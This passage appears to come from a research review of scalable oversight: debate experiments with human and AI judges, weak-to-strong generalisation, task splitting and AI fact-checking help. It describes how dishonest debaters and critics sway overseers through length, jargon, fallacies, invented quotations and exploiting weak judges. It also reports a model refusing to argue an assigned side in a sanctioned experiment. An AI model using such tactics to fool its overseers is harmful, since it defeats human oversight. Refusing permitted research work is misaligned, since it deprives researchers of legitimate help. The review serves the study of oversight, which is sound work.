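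Khan and colleagues found that these judges, unlike the debate team, tended to be underconfident. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A company could use those verdicts as they are and send the remaining third of the questions to someone with more time or knowledge. Judges most often erred because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, so a better debater might have helped more than a better judge.

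The judges who reached 88% accuracy had passed a selection process and practised for weeks. Their accuracy also depended on quotations they could trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

One or two quotations will often settle a question about a story, but in other subjects a lie may be harder to expose. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates on physics puzzles and found that a liar could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could confidently identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their debates about stories. Where it does occur, a more skilful judge may not help much, because even the honest expert cannot show where the mistake is.

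### Non-programmers judging code

Judges who have not read a story lack information, but they could understand the story if they read it. Researchers at New York University tested whether debate would also help judges who lacked understanding. They hired five people who could not program, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. The judges could question the AI debaters and use a search engine.

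In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo, the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, which used Claude 3 Opus and harder programs, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. Across both pilots, they were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that the researchers do not count this against debate, because the judges' success in consultancy meant that the models were not lying well enough to test them. For example, one program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world". The consultant defending the wrong answer, 1, eventually claimed that the text met the condition "through a unique, conceptual logic embedded within the function". Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for the wrong answer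 if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. It sometimes changed sides on easy questions, and on hard ones the model defending the right answer also made mistakes.

The pilots give some idea of what a judge can do without domain knowledge. One judge worked through the computation step by step. Others noticed when a debater contradicted itself or kept avoiding a direct question. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a program that appeared to convert 8 into base 3, which would give 22. One line subtracted where it should have divided, so the real output was 222, and anyone who relied on the program's apparent purpose would have got it wrong.

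Judges rarely used the search engine and did not use it well. Several times they searched for just a variable name, not realising that programmers choose these names themselves, so they are not worth looking up. A more capable liar could have invented rules for the programming language, and these judges would have struggled to find out. A judge needs at least enough domain knowledge to know what to check. One commenter on the post suggested asking both debaters what to search for, which might supply some of that knowledge.

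### Judges with beliefs of their own

Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People often already have opinions on these topics, whereas they seldom have one about a story they haven't read. Carro and colleagues, who built on this design, report that accuracy improved less among Rahman's judges than among their own, though Rahman's judges were more accurate to begin with.

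Carro and colleagues recruited their 507 judges in 2026 through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing. Each judge first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. The AI adviser was always Claude Opus 4.5. There was no hidden text for it to quote, and judges could not check the facts they were given.

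The two statements about supersonic aircraft were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and that it funded research into them and gave up. The debater defending the second statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde, a supersonic airliner, would have known at once that this was wrong, but other judges had to decide which debater to believe.

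Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with 19 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. Of the 80 people who had a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell slightly, to 48.8%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

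A final accuracy of 57.6% is not impressive, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The group also happened to start well below 50%, which left more room to improve. Two further groups read debates individually before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was significant on its own. Across all three groups, the average gain was about ten points, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Debate therefore helped these judges, though probably by less than the headline figure.

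The judges' prior beliefs mattered more than the debate. In the first group, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among judges who began with the right general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with the wrong one. The latter gained the most but still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have specialists check them, and some of the "right" answers may be debatable. Even so, a company that wants debate to correct a common misconception shouldn't fill its panel with people who hold it.

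After 89 people had read a debate, Carro and colleagues also asked them about a different point within the same subject. The judges answered correctly 58% of the time, but the margin of error included 50%, so it is uncertain whether they had learned something general or only who won a particular argument.

### Panels of judges

Combining judges produced the most accurate verdicts in Carro and colleagues' work. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate separately into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant in both cases (p = 0.028).

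Most of that 19-point gain comes from the debate rather than the voting, because the same panels were compared before and after reading it. Across the three groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such judges made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the observed 45 of 72 panels. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct panels to 47. Asking judges how sure they are takes almost no effort, but a difference of two panels is weak evidence that weighting helps.

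Discussion did not help. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. When one person deliberated with two AI models that each defended one of the answers, accuracy went from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a company has three judges, having them vote separately is simpler than having them discuss the answer and seems to work at least as well.

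### Style and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether how an argument was presented could sway a judge when the evidence stayed the same. They used four detective stories, which the judges did not see. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick. It might write at unnecessary length, use technical-sounding jargon, rely on a logical fallacy, or keep returning to the facts it had presented first.

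Each of the 369 judges, recruited through Prolific, decided one debate after a short practice round. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they identified the culprit. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = 0.002), with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to establish an effect for any single trick.

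The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so the tricks had already shown some success. The average also hides a difference between the two speakers. When neither side used a trick, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used one and 50% when the second speaker did. Compared with the debates without tricks, only the second speaker gained from using one, though just 72 people judged those debates.

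Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may simply have been harder. The AI models' results are weak evidence against this, since they got 8 of 12 verdicts right on the untouched debates in the second pair and 5 of 12 in the first. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, found little sign that human judges favoured either position. A company can easily guard against the problem by having debaters write simultaneously and showing the two sides in random order.

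Noticing a trick did not help people judge more accurately. When asked afterwards, 30% correctly named the side that had used one, and 11% could also say what kind it was. Those who named the side were less likely than the others to have voted for it (48% versus 63%), but they were no more accurate overall (52% versus 51%). Some may have voted against a side first and decided later that it was biased. Distrusting the side that uses a trick also helps only when that side is wrong, and in this experiment the truthful side used tricks about half the time.

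People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others and no harder to sway, and familiarity with the particular trick made no difference. Those who knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% against 58%), but this was one of many comparisons and only just statistically significant. The researchers also asked about education but do not report whether it mattered. All of these measures were self-reported, so they are a poor substitute for a test of judging skill.

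The evidence judges focused on may be more informative. In the story about a diamond necklace, 29 of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Several who were wrong reasoned that a colonel with large pockets could have hidden the necklace, and overlooked heel marks in the carpet. In another story, however, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Training judges to look for physical evidence might help in some disputes, but nobody has tried it in a debate experiment yet.

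### How much the judges' skill explains

The table compares the main experiments. The figure for Liu and colleagues covers only debates without a trick.

| Experiment | Judges | What they lacked | Practice | Right after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Mostly experienced debaters | The story | Repeated debates with feedback | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
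| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | Mostly experienced debaters | The story | Repeated debates with feedback | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people selected from 30 | The story | Five weeks | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% alone |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | 5 non-programmers | Knowledge of programming | Earlier work for Khan and colleagues | 80% | 95% with consultancy |
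| Carro and colleagues | 92 online participants | Knowledge of the subject | None | 58% | 41% before the debate |
| Liu and colleagues | 72 online participants | The story | One short debate | 51% | None |

The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that selected and practised judges are 30 points better than people recruited online for a single debate. The two experiments with the highest accuracy gave judges quotations they could trust, and used only questions whose answers careful readers had agreed on. For the innocent suspect, Liu and colleagues chose the one readers most often blamed, so the wrong answer was attractive from the start. The debaters ranged from students to Claude Opus 4.5, and the incentives from 50 cents to a place on a leaderboard.

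Debating experience is not essential for judges, because Khan and colleagues' judges did at least as well as a university debate team. The chance to ask questions doesn't explain their high accuracy either, since they did equally well without it. Practice and trustworthy evidence remain plausible explanations, but no one has separated their effects.

Within single experiments, the best evidence that skill matters comes from Michael and colleagues. Their two best judges decided 36 debates in total and got all of them right, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Some of this must be luck. A judge who is right 84% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of getting 18 debates right in a row, and with several judges, one of them may well do so. Two perfect records suggest real differences between people, but the judges also had different questions and debaters.

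None of these experiments can show where Irving and Askell's threshold of judging ability lies. Below the threshold, the harm would come from debaters who had learned to exploit the judge, but the debaters in these experiments were people or AI models following instructions, and none of the models had trained on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues' least accurate judges improved after a debate, but they might not have if the same debater had spent thousands of rounds learning what they would believe.

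To measure the value of skill directly, researchers could give identical debates to two groups, such as people who passed a screening test and people who failed it. If one group were right 85% of the time and the other 75%, the researchers would need about 250 independent verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Carro and colleagues recruited several hundred people for a single study, as did Liu and colleagues, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

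## Experiments with AI judges of varied strength

Nobody has yet given identical debates to skilled and unskilled people, but researchers have often run the equivalent experiment with AI judges. They can replace a strong judge with a weak one while keeping the questions, debaters and instructions the same, and they can run far more trials than with people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from AI models, about 150 times as many as from people. The judge is usually weaker than the debaters, as a person supervising a more capable AI would be.

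### Debates in front of weak and strong judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared four judges. Gemma 7B was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were roughly equal, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the strongest. Gemini Pro 1.5 also served as the debaters and the consultant throughout. The questions came from nine existing tests, and each had two possible answers.

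On three of the tests, only the debaters could see a text containing the answer, as in the human experiments with short stories. Debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was unaided, but all four judges did best when they could read the text themselves. Companies should therefore show overseers the source material when they can, even if the overseers are not very skilled.

Five other tests, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no hidden text, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was its lower ability. Debate beat consultancy on these tests but had little advantage over letting the judge answer unaided. With debate, Gemma 7B did worse than it did unaided, GPT-3.5 did slightly better (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference (p = 0.1). Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, probably because the debaters were copies of it and gave it little new information.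 The results for Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5 fit Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold of judging ability, but GPT-3.5's gain was small, and the debaters had not been trained to exploit either judge.

Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. A better judge would therefore have helped more on these puzzles than a better debater. In the human experiments, weak arguments from the honest side caused many more of the mistakes.

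Simple attempts to improve the judges didn't work. Showing them six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking them to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

In another version, the consultant argued for whichever answer it believed, which is closer to how people use chatbots. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions that had no hidden text. The judges were about as likely to agree with it when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

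Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested 13 models as both judges and debaters. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. The judge wins if it chooses the right answer, and otherwise the debaters win. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge is right with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)). A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A judge rated 100 points higher is right 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher is right 76%.

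They compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, a measure of general ability. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The second result makes sense because improving both debaters strengthens the honest side as well as the dishonest one. On the fourth set, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, general ability made little difference to either rating.

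Engels and colleagues expect skill at a task to stay flat until a model is capable enough to attempt it, then rise steadily, then level off when there is nothing left to gain. If human judging follows the same curve, extra ability helps only in the middle of the range. The experiment had only 20 questions in each set, too few to show where the middle begins or ends. It also could not show how much debate helped, since a more capable judge would probably have answered more questions correctly without a debate.

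They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the debaters were 400 points above the judge on Chatbot Arena, with a chain of intermediate models between them if that helped. The estimate was 51.7%, barely better than a coin toss. However, it extrapolates well beyond the data, because the 13 models spanned only 274 points.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated why debate helps only some judges. A model proposed and argued for a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was right. The consultancy condition had no critic. The model never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the consultant was not at an artificial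 disadvantage.

The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
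|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

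The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict the gain. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but gained as much as a judge that could solve two-thirds of its programming problems. In the three pairings where the judge gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equally good at this, so the critic's input added nothing useful.

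The judges that gained from a critic nearly always worked through the problem themselves and tested the critic's objections. The other two did much less checking once they had a critic, and tended to summarise its criticism. Their critics were also no better than they were, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from such a critic. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

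Judges that gained from the critic scored within three points of it, so debate raised them to the critic's level but not clearly beyond it. They improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions (7 to 10 percentage points fewer), and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. This helps training more than rejecting fewer right solutions would, because approving a wrong solution rewards a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

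Almost all of the benefit came from the first critique. In the pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit. If people respond in the same way, a company could save much of its overseers' reading time by showing them one independent critique without the rebuttals.

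### Training with a weakened judge

Rebuttals may matter more when the debaters have learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their 2026 mathematics experiment by adding a critic. The model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and the critic received more reward whenever the solver received less.

Debate largely stopped the model from fooling the judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training went on. This matters because a company without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

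In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Adding a critic slowed the decline in this judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Letting the solver reply to the critic, which had not helped the normal judge, slowed the decline further. With this rebuttal, the model in training became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic.

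The rebuttal did not fully restore the judge, however, whose verdicts still matched the correct answers less closely than the normal judge's did, and the model learned more slowly. The two judges declined at a similar rate, and Kenton and colleagues think the rate of decline may matter more than how good a judge is at the start. If they are right, a company should retest its overseers during training rather than rely on a good initial score.

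With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question. When the solver could reply, it also made accusations and wrote in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the critics there were free to agree with the solution and had not been trained to win.

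Turning off a judge's reasoning is more like limiting a person's time than limiting their knowledge. The weakened judge had learned the same mathematics as the normal one but had little chance to use it. The result suggests that an extra rebuttal could partly make up for an overseer's lack of time, but it is weaker evidence about an overseer who doesn't understand the subject.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

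A model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels sometimes becomes more accurate than the supervisor, even without debate. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it at OpenAI by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. This can happen because a strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do.

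They measured the effect with a figure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, and 1 when it is as accurate as if it had trained on correct labels.

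Across 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Training it to keep its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But on the preference predictions that RLHF relies on, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A company using RLHF therefore can't rely on the model to avoid learning its overseers' mistakes.

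On the language questions, a student with a better supervisor started from a higher level and recovered a larger share of the remaining gap. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose at first, then fell with further training as it learned the supervisor's errors.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. The main limits on the student model's performance are how accurate the supervisor is, how well the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy, and how heavily the student trains on the supervisor's labels. By this reasoning, overseers who know when they are unsure are more useful than equally accurate overseers who don't.

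Nobody has yet found a method that reliably closes the gap. When EleutherAI tested several modifications, only one, based on the student's confidence, showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic in 2026. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods for a preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

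The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a full-sized Anthropic model, it gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. The agents could also score each attempt against the correct answers as often as they liked, which a company could not do for work that its overseers were unable to judge.

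The results may also be too optimistic as a guide to human supervision. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably understand human behaviour very well, which could make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a small model's. The student model's pretraining data also included many human-written answers to similar questions, and abilities that no person has ever demonstrated may be harder to draw out.

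### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

Carro and colleagues used the same set of debates with people and AI models, which allows a fairly direct comparison between them. The table shows the results for AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, for comparison with people's rise from 41% to 58%.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
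| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Two other small models also became less accurate. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had much less room to improve than people did.

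Gemma's result is more surprising because it was right far more often than people before the debate and less often afterwards. It seems to have known more about the subjects but been worse at weighing arguments about them. A single measure of general ability, such as a Chatbot Arena rating, cannot capture this difference, so a model that is as capable as a crowd worker overall won't necessarily judge debates equally well.

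The researchers also tried to imitate people with mistaken beliefs by telling models to hold those beliefs. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. By contrast, debate had clearly helped people who began with the wrong belief. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

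Panels of models may also behave differently from panels of people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, partly because copies with the right answer switched to the majority's. Discussion among seven judges from different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Conferring had not helped people, but the drop among copies does not mean that it would harm them, because three people are less alike than three copies of one model.

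Human and AI judges gave more similar results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with hidden stories, debate helped both kinds of judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate is most useful when it supplies missing information, and less useful when it must overturn a belief the judge already holds. AI judges may therefore be reasonable substitutes for people in tests of how to present evidence from a hidden document, but poor ones in tests of how to correct misconceptions.

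AI judges may also be a poor guide to how training affects human judges. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that judging debates was unfamiliar to their models, which had mostly learned to answer questions directly. People, by contrast, have heard arguments all their lives. That six worked examples didn't improve an AI judge is therefore little reason to think practice won't improve a human one.

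AI judges are also usually trained on much the same data as the AIs they supervise, so they may miss the same mistakes. A person would probably miss different ones, and could judge better or worse as a result. This matters less for a company that plans to use last year's model to judge this year's, since the experiments resemble what it will do.

Experiments with AI judges are still a cheap way to find faults in an oversight method before paying people to try it. If a critic can win just by writing more, the designers should fix that first, since people also tend to favour long answers. But the experiments cannot show how skilled human overseers need to be. A company that wants to know whether a critic would help its own overseers would need to measure how well the overseers and the critic each tell right answers from wrong ones, and then see whether the overseers keep checking answers for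 themselves after reading the critique.

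## Splitting tasks up and giving overseers AI help

A company that cannot find skilled enough overseers could try to make the job easier by splitting each task into pieces that ordinary people can judge, as amplification does, or by giving its overseers an AI assistant. Researchers have tried both with real people since 2018, and each has worked in some settings. But somebody still has to know how to split the task, and an overseer with an assistant has to notice when the assistant is wrong.

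### Solving problems in pieces

In late 2018, the non-profit research organisation Ought had groups of 7 to 10 people answer reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam (Ought, 2018). Each participant saw one small part of a problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or break it into smaller questions for the others. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few questions.

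The participants came from OpenAI and similar organisations, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Ought thought they could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also decided that limiting how much each person read would work better than limiting their time, because the 90-second rounds had been frantic.

Ought also tried programming in relay. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes at a time, each passing notes and code to the next. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 hours of combined work, the relay players solved 4 of 40 puzzles, though 15 of the 40 had chains of five people or fewer.

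The longest chain had 41 people. One line of their program handled a digit wrongly, and nobody fixed it because each player's ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the bug. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. On other puzzles, reading the notes took the full ten minutes. Players therefore needed to be good at defining tasks for someone who didn't understand the whole puzzle. They still needed to know how to program, and Ought noted that some of them could not have solved these puzzles alone either.

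### Judging arguments one step at a time

Overseers usually judge answers, which is often easier than producing them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which two experts read a music review and gave different answers to a question about it. One expert was trying to trick the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, but could ask up to six further questions. For each one, another judge chose between two expert answers in the same way. The experts could not misquote the review.

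Ought could not show that judges reliably picked the honest answer. One game ran for more than two months and involved 42 questions and 22 participants without reaching a verdict. Ought had expected players to discover good ways of questioning the experts, but many of their strategies suited only this game. It concluded that a few people would need to focus on devising strategies, and that a background in probability and logic would help them. Splitting the work still required skilled people, though it may have reduced the number needed.

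For its next experiment, Ought (2020) had its own staff prepare the arguments. One staff member read a Roger Ebert film review, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported that claim with smaller claims and quotations. A colleague chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one small claim with up to 200 characters of quotations on each side, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The main claim passed only if every step did.

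Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the method gave the right verdict on 34 of 49 claims (69%). It accepted 1 of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The 69% is optimistic because the researchers chose the pass mark after seeing the judgements, and three other settings gave between 55% and 67%. A single layer of argument reached 65%, so the second layer may not have helped.

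Because every step had to pass, one mistake by a judge or by the staff who built the arguments could get a true claim rejected. Ought examined 12 true claims that the method had rejected under one setting and found that the staff's mistakes had contributed to eight of the rejections.

The judges' main weakness was failing to notice missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The supporting points were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. These seem sufficient, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only by quoting the review, so they could not point out the gap. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted in the same setting. Ought suggested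 letting the opposing expert reply in their own words and giving judges more practice and feedback.

### Judging summaries of unread books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had more success in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels with the help of people who had not read them. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. People wrote summaries of these passages and compared the model's attempts. The program then joined 10 to 13 of the model's summaries into a new text for the model to summarise, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book. Nobody had to read more than a few pages to make a judgement. Having someone read the whole book before judging its summary would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

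To test the result, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes accumulated from one stage to the next.

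The overseers were fluent in English and thoroughly trained, and a second person often reviewed their work. They did not need to be literary scholars, but any of them could have judged a summary of the whole book after reading it. Splitting the task therefore saved them time and did not have to make up for missing knowledge.

Splitting up a task can cause errors, as happened with a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only that passage and summaries of earlier ones, and it wrote that the person had asked for "her hand in marriage".

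An overseer comparing summaries of that passage would have had the same limited view, and might well have preferred the one that mentioned marriage because it seemed more informative. At the next stage, the overseer would have seen a dozen summaries, one of which reported a proposal. Wu and colleagues told overseers to judge a summary only against the text in front of them, so a conscientious overseer would have marked down any summary that left out such an important event. The final summary could then have included a proposal that never happened, even though everyone had followed the instructions.

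A more skilled overseer would not have helped much at any of these stages, unless they already knew the novel. The person who designed the split could have helped more by showing overseers the text on either side of each passage, or by letting them open the original when a summary looked odd. Wu and colleagues liked the second idea but did not adopt it, partly because their model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. They did ask people to mark uncertain readings with "[maybe]", but this works only if someone notices that a phrase could have two meanings.

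The designer therefore has to predict which facts in one piece could change the meaning of another, and that takes knowledge of the kind of material. Even a good designer may not be able to split some tasks. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Current models can read a whole novel at once and no longer need the split, but their overseers still can't read a novel every time they compare two summaries.

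### What an AI assistant should show

An AI assistant can do part of the work while the overseer still judges the whole. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. They asked people recruited from Prolific, who had no particular skill at checking facts, to judge whether single sentences from the company's chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined the correct answers. Individually, the recruits were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

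The AI checked each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of runs that agreed to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of runs agreed, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the other 1,638 to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This partly solves the problem of sorting questions by difficulty, because an AI can do the sorting if its confidence is lower on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. However, the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones.

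They then tried nine kinds of AI help, giving each to a different group of people. The table shows how individuals did on the 280 hard sentences with no help and with two of the nine kinds. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
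| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning followed it whether it was right or wrong, so they gained little overall. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. Quotations without a verdict were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). When several people saw these quotations and voted on each hard sentence, accuracy over all the sentences reached 91.3%, though some of them had practised in earlier rounds.

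Jain and colleagues also showed one group two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. People in this group did not defer to the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than with no help. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

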